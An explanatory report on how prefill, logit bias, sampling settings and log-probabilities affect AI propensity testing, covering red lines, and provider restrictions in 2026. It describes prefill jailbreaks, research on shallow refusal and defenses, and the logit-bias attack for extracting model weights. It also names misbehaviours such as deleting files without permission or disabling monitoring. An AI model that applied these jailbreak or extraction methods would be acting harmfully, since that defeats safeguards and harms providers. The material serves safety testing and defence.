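# Prefill, logit bias and log-probabilities in the scope of AI propensity testing

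## What do these controls do, and what does a propensity test measure?

Most people use a large language model through a chat application, while developers send requests from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). An API request can include settings that a chat window does not show. A few of these settings, called low-level controls, act on the words of the model's reply or the probabilities behind them, not the user's request. Prefill lets the caller write the start of the reply. Logit bias makes chosen words more or less likely, and sampling settings such as temperature control how random the choice of words is. Log-probabilities show the caller how probable each word was, without changing the reply.

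A propensity test measures how often a model does something unwanted, such as deceiving a user or deleting files without permission, under stated conditions. The developer or an outside evaluator runs the model many times and reports a rate. That rate is useful mostly for predicting how the model will behave in use, where API users can change a good deal about how it runs. So a tester has to decide whether the rate covers requests that use low-level controls, which is hard without knowing what those controls do to a reply.

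### How a model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, it computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of tokens or more. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable.

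The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Models that reason before answering produce their reasoning the same way.

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. An early token can therefore change everything after it. Opening a reply with "No" makes some continuations likely and others very unlikely, and the model can retract the word only by writing more, since it cannot delete it.

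Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different replies on different runs. For a fixed request and fixed settings, a model's tendency to do something is a probability, which a tester estimates by counting how often the model does it across runs.

### Prefill

With prefill, the caller supplies the opening tokens of the reply before the model samples any, and the model computes its scores as though those tokens were already part of its reply. In an example from Anthropic's older developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks Claude for its favorite color. The caller has already written that Claude would pick green "because", so Claude only has to supply a reason. In a later version of the guide, Anthropic warns that a prefill ending in a space causes an error. Prefill works on tokens, and a space usually belongs to the same token as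 the word that follows it.

The guide's example is a partial-turn prefill, which is text at the start of the current reply, often cut off mid-sentence, that the model must continue. A full-turn prefill is a complete earlier turn that the model didn't write but that the conversation presents as its own. This needs no special feature, because the caller's program supplies the conversation. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's chat APIs, each request contains a list of the messages so far, labeled by role, with the model's messages labeled "assistant". The format doesn't prevent the program from including an assistant message that the model never produced.

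Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used both kinds on deliberately trivial questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rephrasings, and then inserted text in favor of the other answer. They did this in three ways:

- They wrote roughly the first 25 words of the reply and cut them off mid-sentence.
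- They wrote part of the model's reasoning, also cut off mid-sentence, so that the model had to go on reasoning before it answered.
- They wrote a complete earlier answer, followed by a user message asking for one final choice.

The first two are partial-turn prefills and the third is a full-turn prefill. In Wang and colleagues' sample transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 normally prefers indie games, and it still ends up choosing them in all three cases despite the inserted argument for blockbusters. A prefill fixes only the tokens it contains. The model generates the rest, although the prefill shifts the probabilities of what comes next, sometimes by a lot.

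A partial-turn prefill leaves the model in the middle of a sentence, where grammar alone rules out most ways of changing course, whereas a full-turn prefill has it begin a new reply whose first token is unconstrained. A provider can refuse to continue a half-written reply and still accept a conversation history that the caller has made up, so full-turn prefill may be available where partial-turn prefill is not.

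### Logit bias

Logit bias acts one step later, between the scores and the softmax. The caller names some tokens and gives each a number, which OpenAI limits to the range from -100 to 100. The API adds that number to the token's score before sampling. With a bias bᵢ on token i, and zero for every token the caller did not name, the probability becomes proportional to exp(zᵢ + bᵢ):

pᵢ′ = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

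Adding a bias b to one token's logit z changes that token's weight from exp(z) to exp(z + b), which equals eᵇ × exp(z). The other tokens' weights stay the same. A token's odds are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens, p / (1 − p), so the bias multiplies the token's odds by exactly eᵇ.

If a token has a probability of 1%, such as the word "teal" in an answer about colors, its odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. A logit bias of +5 multiplies those odds by e⁵, about 148, which gives odds of about 1.5 and a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or about 60%. The other tokens share the remaining 40% in the same proportions as before, so a color that had a probability of 50% falls to about 20%.

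| Bias on a token that starts at 1% | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0.0067 | 0.007% |
| -1 | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| +1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| +5 | 148 | 60% |
| +10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The effect is far from linear, which explains OpenAI's advice that values between -1 and 1 make a token slightly more or less likely, while values near -100 or 100 ban it or force it. At +100 the multiplier is about 10⁴³, enough to make almost any token certain. OpenAI says the exact effect varies by model.

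Logit bias has two practical limits. It applies at every position in the reply, so a large positive value can produce the same token over and over. It also applies to individual tokens, and a word often has several token forms, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. A caller who bans one form leaves the others available, along with every synonym.

### Sampling settings and log-probabilities

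Sampling settings change the probabilities of all tokens at once. Temperature, usually written T, divides every token's score z before the softmax, so that probabilities become proportional to exp(z / T). If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the more likely one rises to about 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 67% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the most likely token each time.

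Top-k and top-p both exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first two, and the third can no longer occur. So if a kind of misbehavior nearly always starts with an unlikely token, a test with a low top-p or a low temperature can produce a rate of zero for a model that would sometimes misbehave at the default settings.

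Requesting log-probabilities does not change the reply. The API returns the natural logarithm of the probability of each token the model wrote. OpenAI's API can also return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A probability of 60% has a log-probability of about -0.51, and a probability of 1% has a log-probability of about -4.61. Logarithms are convenient for long replies because multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives an extremely small number, whereas adding their logarithms does not.

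### What people use them for

Most uses of prefill are mundane. A developer whose program expects data in JSON, a standard machine-readable format, can prefill an opening brace so that the model skips the introduction and starts with the data. In a long role-play, prefilling the character's name in square brackets helps Anthropic's model stay in character. Groq, a company that serves models through its own API, lists similar uses in *Assistant Message Prefilling*: skipping preambles, enforcing a format and keeping a conversation consistent.

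Logit bias suits short tasks with a fixed set of answers. For example, a developer sorting customer messages into "complaint" and "other" can force the model to choose between two label tokens and stop after one. Log-probabilities then provide a rough confidence score, so the developer can accept a label with a probability of 98% automatically and send one with 55% to a person. *OpenAI Provider*, a documentation page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, shows the opposite use of logit bias, in which a value of -100 prevents a token from appearing. It also recommends log-probabilities for understanding how a model is behaving.

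Developers often no longer need a prefill to get JSON, because they can use newer features such as structured outputs. The developer supplies a schema, which formally describes the fields the reply must contain, and the API guarantees a reply that fits it. AI SDK describes this as a form of grammar-guided generation, with the schema as the grammar.

Wang and colleagues note that safety researchers use prefill to test, among other things, how a model continues from text it did not write. Other people have used some of the controls to get around a model's refusals, and several providers have restricted them.

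### Capability, propensity and red lines

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A system can have one without the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but biased by gender or age. It could produce the best allocation but regularly does not. A capability test that removed those attributes from the data would not detect this bias.

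A capability test looks for the most a model can do, so the tester should try anything that might bring out the capability, and one clean success can be enough to show that the model has it. A propensity test measures how often something happens under particular conditions, so changing the conditions changes what is measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains both kinds of test. For many dangerous capabilities, the company measured whichever version of the model scored highest, and the versions it tested during training included some without safety training. For its other results, including the overall rate of misaligned behavior, Anthropic reports on the final, publicly available version unless it specifies otherwise.

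According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. Affordances are roughly what the model's setup allows it to do.

A propensity result becomes a basis for decisions when someone compares it with a red line. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) defines red lines as behaviors that AI systems must not exhibit, and criticizes current practice for mostly setting them one forbidden output at a time. Others use the term for a threshold that triggers a large response from a developer or a government. Even supporters of such thresholds interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought it would be difficult to make them measurable. One interviewee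 complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it reflects the abstract risk behind it.

For propensity testing, a useful red line states a frequency, a severity, or both. "The model deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions" sets a frequency, while "The model never disables its own monitoring" describes behavior so severe that one case crosses the line. The first is hard to check because a tester needs about 30,000 independent sessions without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. Both statements are incomplete until they specify which sessions they cover.

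### The deployment envelope

A test result's deployment envelope is the set of configurations it is supposed to cover. A configuration includes the model version, the settings, the prompts, the tools available to the model and the route by which people reach it. The envelope matters because a model's tendencies change with its configuration. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts alone to shift six model families toward or away from traits such as risk aversion, and could measure how far each had shifted. They also criticize the usual practice of summarizing a propensity as a single rate, because that rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. They instead estimate an underlying level of the trait that predicts behavior on new tasks, but tests of misbehavior still commonly report rates.

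Covering many situations helps with only part of this. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios, which vary what happens to the model, such as how much pressure it faces. A tester could keep adding scenarios and still send every request with the same settings and no prefill.

The settings developers can use also change from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers could turn off reasoning at most effort levels in Claude Opus 5 but cannot turn it off in Opus 5.5. The default effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, fell from high to medium. Opus 5.5 also rejects requests that force it to use a tool. A misbehavior rate measured on Opus 5 with reasoning off therefore describes a configuration that Opus 5.5 does not offer. OpenAI also warns that support for individual settings differs between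 models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Low-level controls raise the same issue more acutely, because with prefill the caller writes part of the behavior under test. The measured rate of misbehavior can depend heavily on how many test requests use prefill. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary requests and in 20% of requests that carry a certain kind of prefill. If 1 in 100 test requests uses the prefill, the overall rate is about 0.3%. If half of them do, it is about 10%. A tester who leaves prefill out reports 0.1%, which is accurate for people using the chat application but far too low for a developer whose product sends that prefill with every request.

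## How have these controls been used in jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. Of these controls, prefill matters most for jailbreaks because it lets the caller skip the point at which the model would have refused. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI study, tested more than 20 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models and found every model vulnerable, with success rates approaching 100%. Several providers have switched prefill off for models they host, but no provider can do so for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

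Researchers have also used the other controls. The survey *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that even limited access to a model's output probabilities can be enough to break its safety training, though such attacks may work less well through a restrictive API. Other researchers have made refusals less likely by changing token scores directly, as logit bias does. But the attacks of this kind in *Strategic Deflection* (2025) rely on control over how an open-weight model generates text, and an API's logit-bias setting gives only part of that control.

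### Why the start of a reply matters

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and much of its effect falls on the first few words of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested chat versions of two early open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. Llama opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma used a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

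The researchers then made the base versions of the same models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal phrase. Llama's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Even a base model usually continues a refusal once it has begun, because that is how refusals usually go in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening of a reply.

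To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models at each position along a set of harmful replies. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D = Σᵥ pᵥ ln(pᵥ / qᵥ)

Here pᵥ is the probability that the chat model gives to token v at that position, qᵥ is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. D was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so a chat model already some way into a harmful reply predicts roughly what the base model would. Prefilling more tokens of a harmful reply raised the rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50%.

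This also explains why varying the sampling settings alone has worked as a jailbreak. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal will occasionally sample a different first token, and it then tends to continue the response that token began.

Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write example replies don't start giving harmful advice and then refuse. A model that trains on its own replies rarely starts with harmful advice either, so it gets little training in stopping partway.

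*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of an example reply. The derivative of that loss with respect to the token's score is −(1 − p), so training pushes the score up strongly when p is low and barely at all when p is close to 1. A refusal's first token might have a probability of 2% in the base model, which gives a push of 0.98, while a later token with a probability of 95% gets a push of 0.05.

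Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each token once a reply is under way. In their tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 50%. The real effect is therefore in the same direction as the theorem's but weaker. Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful text later in a reply can lead a model to abandon even a long refusal, so protecting only the opening is not enough.

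One remedy is to train models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues found that this helped, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that it mostly moves the point of failure further into the reply. After a harmful prefill of 500 tokens, the ordinary chat version of Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. A version with the extra training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, so roughly half the attacks still worked. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

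*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow in this sense, though it cites the 2024 work as its evidence. Most of the detailed measurements come from small open-weight models.

### Where refusal fails inside the model

A model might comply after a prefill because it no longer recognizes the request as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and continues anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) tested these explanations on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A prefill reduced the refusal rate of the main test model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 100% to 3%.

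Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that Qwen complied with after a prefill scored 0.975 on average, while harmless requests scored 0.055. So Qwen's activations still marked the requests as harmful even when it complied. This is partly true by construction, because a model processes text from left to right, and a prefill that comes after the request cannot change the activations for the request itself.

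The failure must then occur in the reply. Kwon added the internal signal for harm back at different positions in the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it across the first half of this stretch brought the refusal rate back to 42%, about the same as adding it across the whole stretch (41%). The rate was only 6% when the signal was added across the second half, even at double strength, and 9% when it was added at the first position alone. The critical part of the reply is therefore longer than one token but ends early.

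In another experiment, Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, attention being how a model draws on earlier tokens. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, whereas a control that removed an equal amount of attention to other text left them at 1%. In the base model, which has no safety training for a prefill to disable, the same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the control again had no effect. Kwon concludes that prefill works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account.

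Kwon found no single component that controls refusal. The model still refused after Kwon removed any one attention head, a small unit that performs part of the attention computation, or a whole attention layer in the middle of the network. Refusal is vulnerable at a particular position in the reply, even though the computation behind it is spread across the model.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to the largest models. Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, with some checks at 7 and 14 billion parameters and none at frontier scale. Prefill was also less effective on the larger models, where the 7-billion-parameter model still refused 24% of harmful requests and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 15%. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention to the prefill did not clearly restore refusals.

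A prefill cannot affect a filter that reads only the user's request, so a test of the bare model may overstate how often an attack would succeed against a product with such a filter. But the filter still has to recognize the request as harmful. Kwon's probe caught every harmful request in the main test set, but gave harmful requests with different wording an average score of only 0.49.

### Defenses and what they leave unsolved

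Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way when someone changes the context around a request. Gautam, Shah and colleagues applied it to prefill in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026). They first recorded the probabilities the model gives to the first token of its reply when there is no prefill. They then trained it to give similar probabilities at every position along a harmful prefill, so that it would be about as likely to start refusing partway through a sentence as at the beginning. They also trained it on some ordinary refusals.

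Their metric, the Prefill Attack Rate (PAR), subtracts the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one:

PAR = P(comply | request and prefill) − P(comply | request alone)

In tests on 50 held-out pairs of requests and prefills, the training reduced PAR from 52% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 0% for Gemma-3-27B. PAR measures only what the prefill adds, so a PAR of zero does not show that a model is safe. A model that complied with 30% of harmful requests both with and without a prefill would score zero.

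Gautam and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. Matching attention patterns left PAR at 46% on Llama and 36% on Gemma. Matching activations left it at 50% on Llama and raised it to 80% on Gemma. Both methods compare the model's states while it reads the request. Those states are identical with and without a prefill, so the model has almost nothing to learn from the comparison.

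The successful version still needs a larger test. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate on similar attacks could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The researchers trained only small sets of added weights on two models, and they tested with a fixed set of prefills rather than having an attacker search for ones that get past the training.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, November 2026) tracked two internal signals, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Both weakened as the model read a harmful prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal remained above that level. The J-Anchor method, which needs no retraining, reads both signals just before the reply begins. If they are high enough, it sets a target for the refusal signal and pushes the signal back up whenever it falls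 too low, during the prefill and while the model writes the rest of the reply.

Yang and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These are their results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, with the success rate without J-Anchor first and the rate with it second:

| Model | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% |
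| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% |

The clearest gap is the remaining 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. J-Anchor also made some models refuse more harmless requests. On one test set, Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate for these requests rose from 11.7% to 17.0%. Both Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off, and the main experiments include no attacker who adapts to the defense. J-Anchor works only if whoever runs the model leaves it on, so it can protect a hosted model but not one an attacker has downloaded.

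Any-Depth Alignment, a defense by Zhang and colleagues, repeatedly inserts the marker that opens the model's turn into the reply, which prompts the model to reassess what it is writing. In one version, a probe reads the model's activations at the marker and stops the reply if they indicate harm. Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, with almost no false refusals on Gemma 2. Yang and colleagues compared the same version with their own method and found that it raised false refusals on Gemma 4 from 12.0% to 60.4% on one test set. A defense may therefore cause many more false refusals on one model than on another.

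The benefit of a defense can differ just as much between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a training method cut average attack success under prefill from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. After training, three of the models were at or below 5.5%, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%.

### Why there is no single rate under prefill

Two of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B before applying any defense and got quite different results. Gautam and colleagues measured a PAR of 52%. Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 54% to 65% with short prefills and 88% to 90% with long ones. Part of the difference comes from the metric. On one of Yang and colleagues' test sets, the model complied with 65% of requests with a short prefill and 6% without one, so its PAR would be 59%.

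The wording of the prefill matters too. In Kwon's study, six prefills that differed in length and phrasing produced refusal rates from 0% to 37%. The way the tester grades replies also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so a model that recovered later would count as having failed. Yang and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the new text was harmful.

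A tester who tries several prefills on each request also has to decide what counts as success. For example, if each of 20 prefills works 5% of the time, independently of the others, a caller who picks one at random succeeds on 5% of requests, while an attacker who tries all 20 succeeds on about 64%. Neither rate covers prefills that the tester didn't think of. Struppek and colleagues found that some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills but remained vulnerable to ones tailored to the model, so a low rate may only mean that the tester used the wrong prefills.

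## Which models still offer these controls, and why were they restricted?

Testers can only use the controls that an API accepts, and that list shrank quickly during 2026. Anthropic and Google stopped letting callers prefill replies on their newer models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all restricted sampling settings, and log-probabilities became harder to get from Google and OpenAI. Some older models still accept these controls, and people who run open-weight models on their own hardware can still use all of them.

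An API that doesn't support a control may reject the whole request with an error, usually HTTP status 400 (invalid request), or ignore the setting and answer as though the caller had never sent it. The table shows the availability of these controls in early December 2026.

| Control | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-turn prefill | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Available |
| Partial-turn prefill | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected |
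| Partial-turn prefill | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Rejected |
| Partial-turn prefill | Gemini 4 | Not supported |
| Partial-turn prefill | Models that Groq serves | Available |
| Sampling settings | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Available |
| Sampling settings | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected unless left at the default |
| Sampling settings | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
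| Sampling settings | Gemini 4 | Not supported; Google's migration guide does not specify whether the API ignores or rejects them |
| Sampling settings, log-probabilities | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| Sampling settings, log-probabilities | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Available only with reasoning off |
| Log-probabilities | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available |
| Log-probabilities | Gemini 3.x | Not returned |
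| Logit bias | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Available |
| Logit bias | GPT-6 line | Unclear |
| All of them | Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | Available |

### Anthropic

Anthropic stopped accepting partial-turn prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed in April, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's API has never offered logit bias or log-probabilities.

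Anthropic extended both limits to Haiku, its line of fast, cheap models, on October 7. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can break on Haiku 5.5, where prefill and sampling settings can each cause an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts custom sampling settings, but sending them has become less convenient. According to the same notes' August entries, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library dropped all three settings from the functions that send messages, so a tester would need an older version of the library or a request built by hand.

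The newest restriction concerns the model's earlier reasoning. When a Claude model reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The caller can't read the block but sends it back with each later request, so the model has access to the reasoning behind its earlier answers. Callers used to be able to edit the conversation before a block, such as an old user message, and the model would still read the block.

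According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools or messages that originally came before each thinking block have changed. If they have, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the affected blocks. In that case, the model answers without that part of its reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks.

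On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, this check applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. It applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. The same rules cover customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

The check covers only what comes before a thinking block, so a tester can still invent a conversation history that contains no thinking blocks. But on an affected account, the tester can't change an early message in a real conversation and keep the reasoning that followed it. This rules out altering a single fact early in a long task to see whether the model, with its later reasoning intact, still misbehaves.

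### Google

Google restricted both prefill and sampling settings when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on July 21, 2026. The API rejects requests to these models if the last non-empty turn belongs to the model, which is how callers used to prefill a reply. In Google's example, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello world" and the caller starts the reply with "Translation:", which now returns an error. The API also ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on both models, and Google has announced that future generations will reject these settings.

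Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, handles unsupported settings on the same model in different ways. Its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* also covers frequency and presence penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text. Custom penalties cause an error, but the API accepts a custom temperature without applying it. So a tester who gets an error from one unsupported setting can't assume that the others would cause errors too.

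Google made Argon, its first Gemini 4 model, generally available on October 13 (Google, 2026), and three more followed in November. Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove sampling settings, both penalties, and prefilled model turns. It says that an outdated reasoning setting causes an error on Gemini 4, but not whether setting the temperature does too. Google's July announcement suggests that the API will reject temperature settings, which a tester can check with one request.

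Log-probabilities disappeared with less explanation. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that neither of Google's APIs returned log-probabilities for these two models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied that this was working as intended for all 3.X models, but gave no reason. The thread doesn't show whether that person works for Google, so the reply is weaker evidence than the company's own documentation.

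### OpenAI

OpenAI's documentation for its chat API describes no way to make the model continue an unfinished reply. A feature called predicted outputs resembles prefill in that the caller supplies text the reply will probably contain, such as a long file that needs a small edit. OpenAI can return the reply faster where the model's own tokens match that text, but the model can still write something different.

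OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so the controls are unavailable on those models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. A tester who wants log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra must therefore turn off its reasoning, which runs at medium effort by default, and test a configuration that many users never see.

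It is less clear whether GPT-6 models accept logit bias. OpenAI's general reference page still documents it, and its list of settings to remove for GPT-6 doesn't include it, but OpenAI's earlier reasoning models generally rejected it. Until OpenAI documents the setting for each GPT-6 model, it is sensible to send a trial request and check that the bias changes the output.

Some errors may come from bugs rather than deliberate restrictions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four GPT-5 models with reasoning off. All four returned log-probabilities for the tokens they had written, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives at each position. Another user later found that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. This looks more like a bug than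 a policy. When OpenAI has deliberately blocked a request, its API returns a message such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", so testers should record which kind of error they receive.

### Open-weight models

Groq, which mostly serves open-weight models, still documents prefill. Companies that host such models also commonly offer sampling settings. For example, EmpirioLabs, a small hosting company, lets users set the temperature from 0 to 2 and adjust top-p on one of Google's Gemma 4 models. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, about three months before it stopped letting users change the same settings on its newer Gemini models.

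A host can still restrict what its customers do, but a person who downloads the weights has no such limits. The scores are on their own computer, so they can read the score of every token in the vocabulary and add any number to it. They can write the first sentence of the reply, or of the reasoning before it, because the software treats both as ordinary text. They can also change the weights, which goes well beyond what any API setting permits.

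This makes the deployment envelope of an open-weight model much wider than that of a hosted one. If a developer releases a model's weights and also offers the model through an API without prefill, a misbehavior rate measured through the API applies only to use through the API. The developer can't narrow the envelope later, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

### Model extraction

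The oldest security reason for restricting these controls is the risk of model theft, not misbehavior. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a caller could use logit bias and log-probabilities together to copy part of a model's weights through an ordinary API.

The attack relies on how a model computes its scores. In the last step, the model multiplies its final internal state by a large table of weights:

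z = Wh

Here z is the list of scores for the whole vocabulary, h is the internal state, a list of d numbers, and W is the table, with one row for each token. In the models studied, d was a few thousand at most, while the vocabularies had tens of thousands of tokens. Because h has only d numbers, the lists of scores contain at most d independent directions, however many prompts a caller tries. Someone who collects more than d of these lists can count the directions to learn d, the width of the model. The same calculation also yields W, up to an unknown d × d transformation.

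The APIs didn't return full lists of scores, only the log-probabilities of a few top tokens. Logit bias supplied the rest. Suppose an API returns five log-probabilities. The caller picks five tokens and adds the same large bias b to each, which pushes them to the top of the list. Every log-probability equals the token's biased score minus one shared term from the softmax, so subtracting one from another removes both that term and the bias:

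ln pᵢ′ − ln pᵣ′ = (zᵢ + b) − (zᵣ + b) = zᵢ − zᵣ

The caller can recover every token's score relative to token r by keeping r in every batch and changing the other four tokens until the whole vocabulary is covered.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack doesn't recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a model's weights. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Limiting the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities makes the attack slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a version of it works with logit bias alone.

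### Distillation, engineering and jailbreaks

Anthropic says it introduced preserved thinking to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It explains that a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The company describes campaigns that do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. It applied preserved thinking to new accounts first because it sees the most abuse there. It also argues that a model trained on stolen reasoning can pick up dangerous capabilities without the safeguards Anthropic added to its own models.

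Log-probabilities would also help with distillation, because the person training the copy could see how likely the original model was to choose each of 20 words, instead of seeing only the word it sampled. Companies therefore have a plausible motive for withholding them, but OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction in its GPT-6 guide, and there was none in the reply on Google's forum.

Google gives an engineering reason for restricting sampling settings, saying that Gemini 3.x models manage their own sampling "for optimal results". It advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction. For testers, this is a weak substitute for a temperature near zero, because the software still samples at random from whatever probabilities the instruction produces.

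A provider that wants to watermark all of its output may have another technical reason to control sampling. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 so that others can identify it as AI-generated, but text from a request with custom sampling settings might not carry the watermark. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for rejecting the settings on other models, though.

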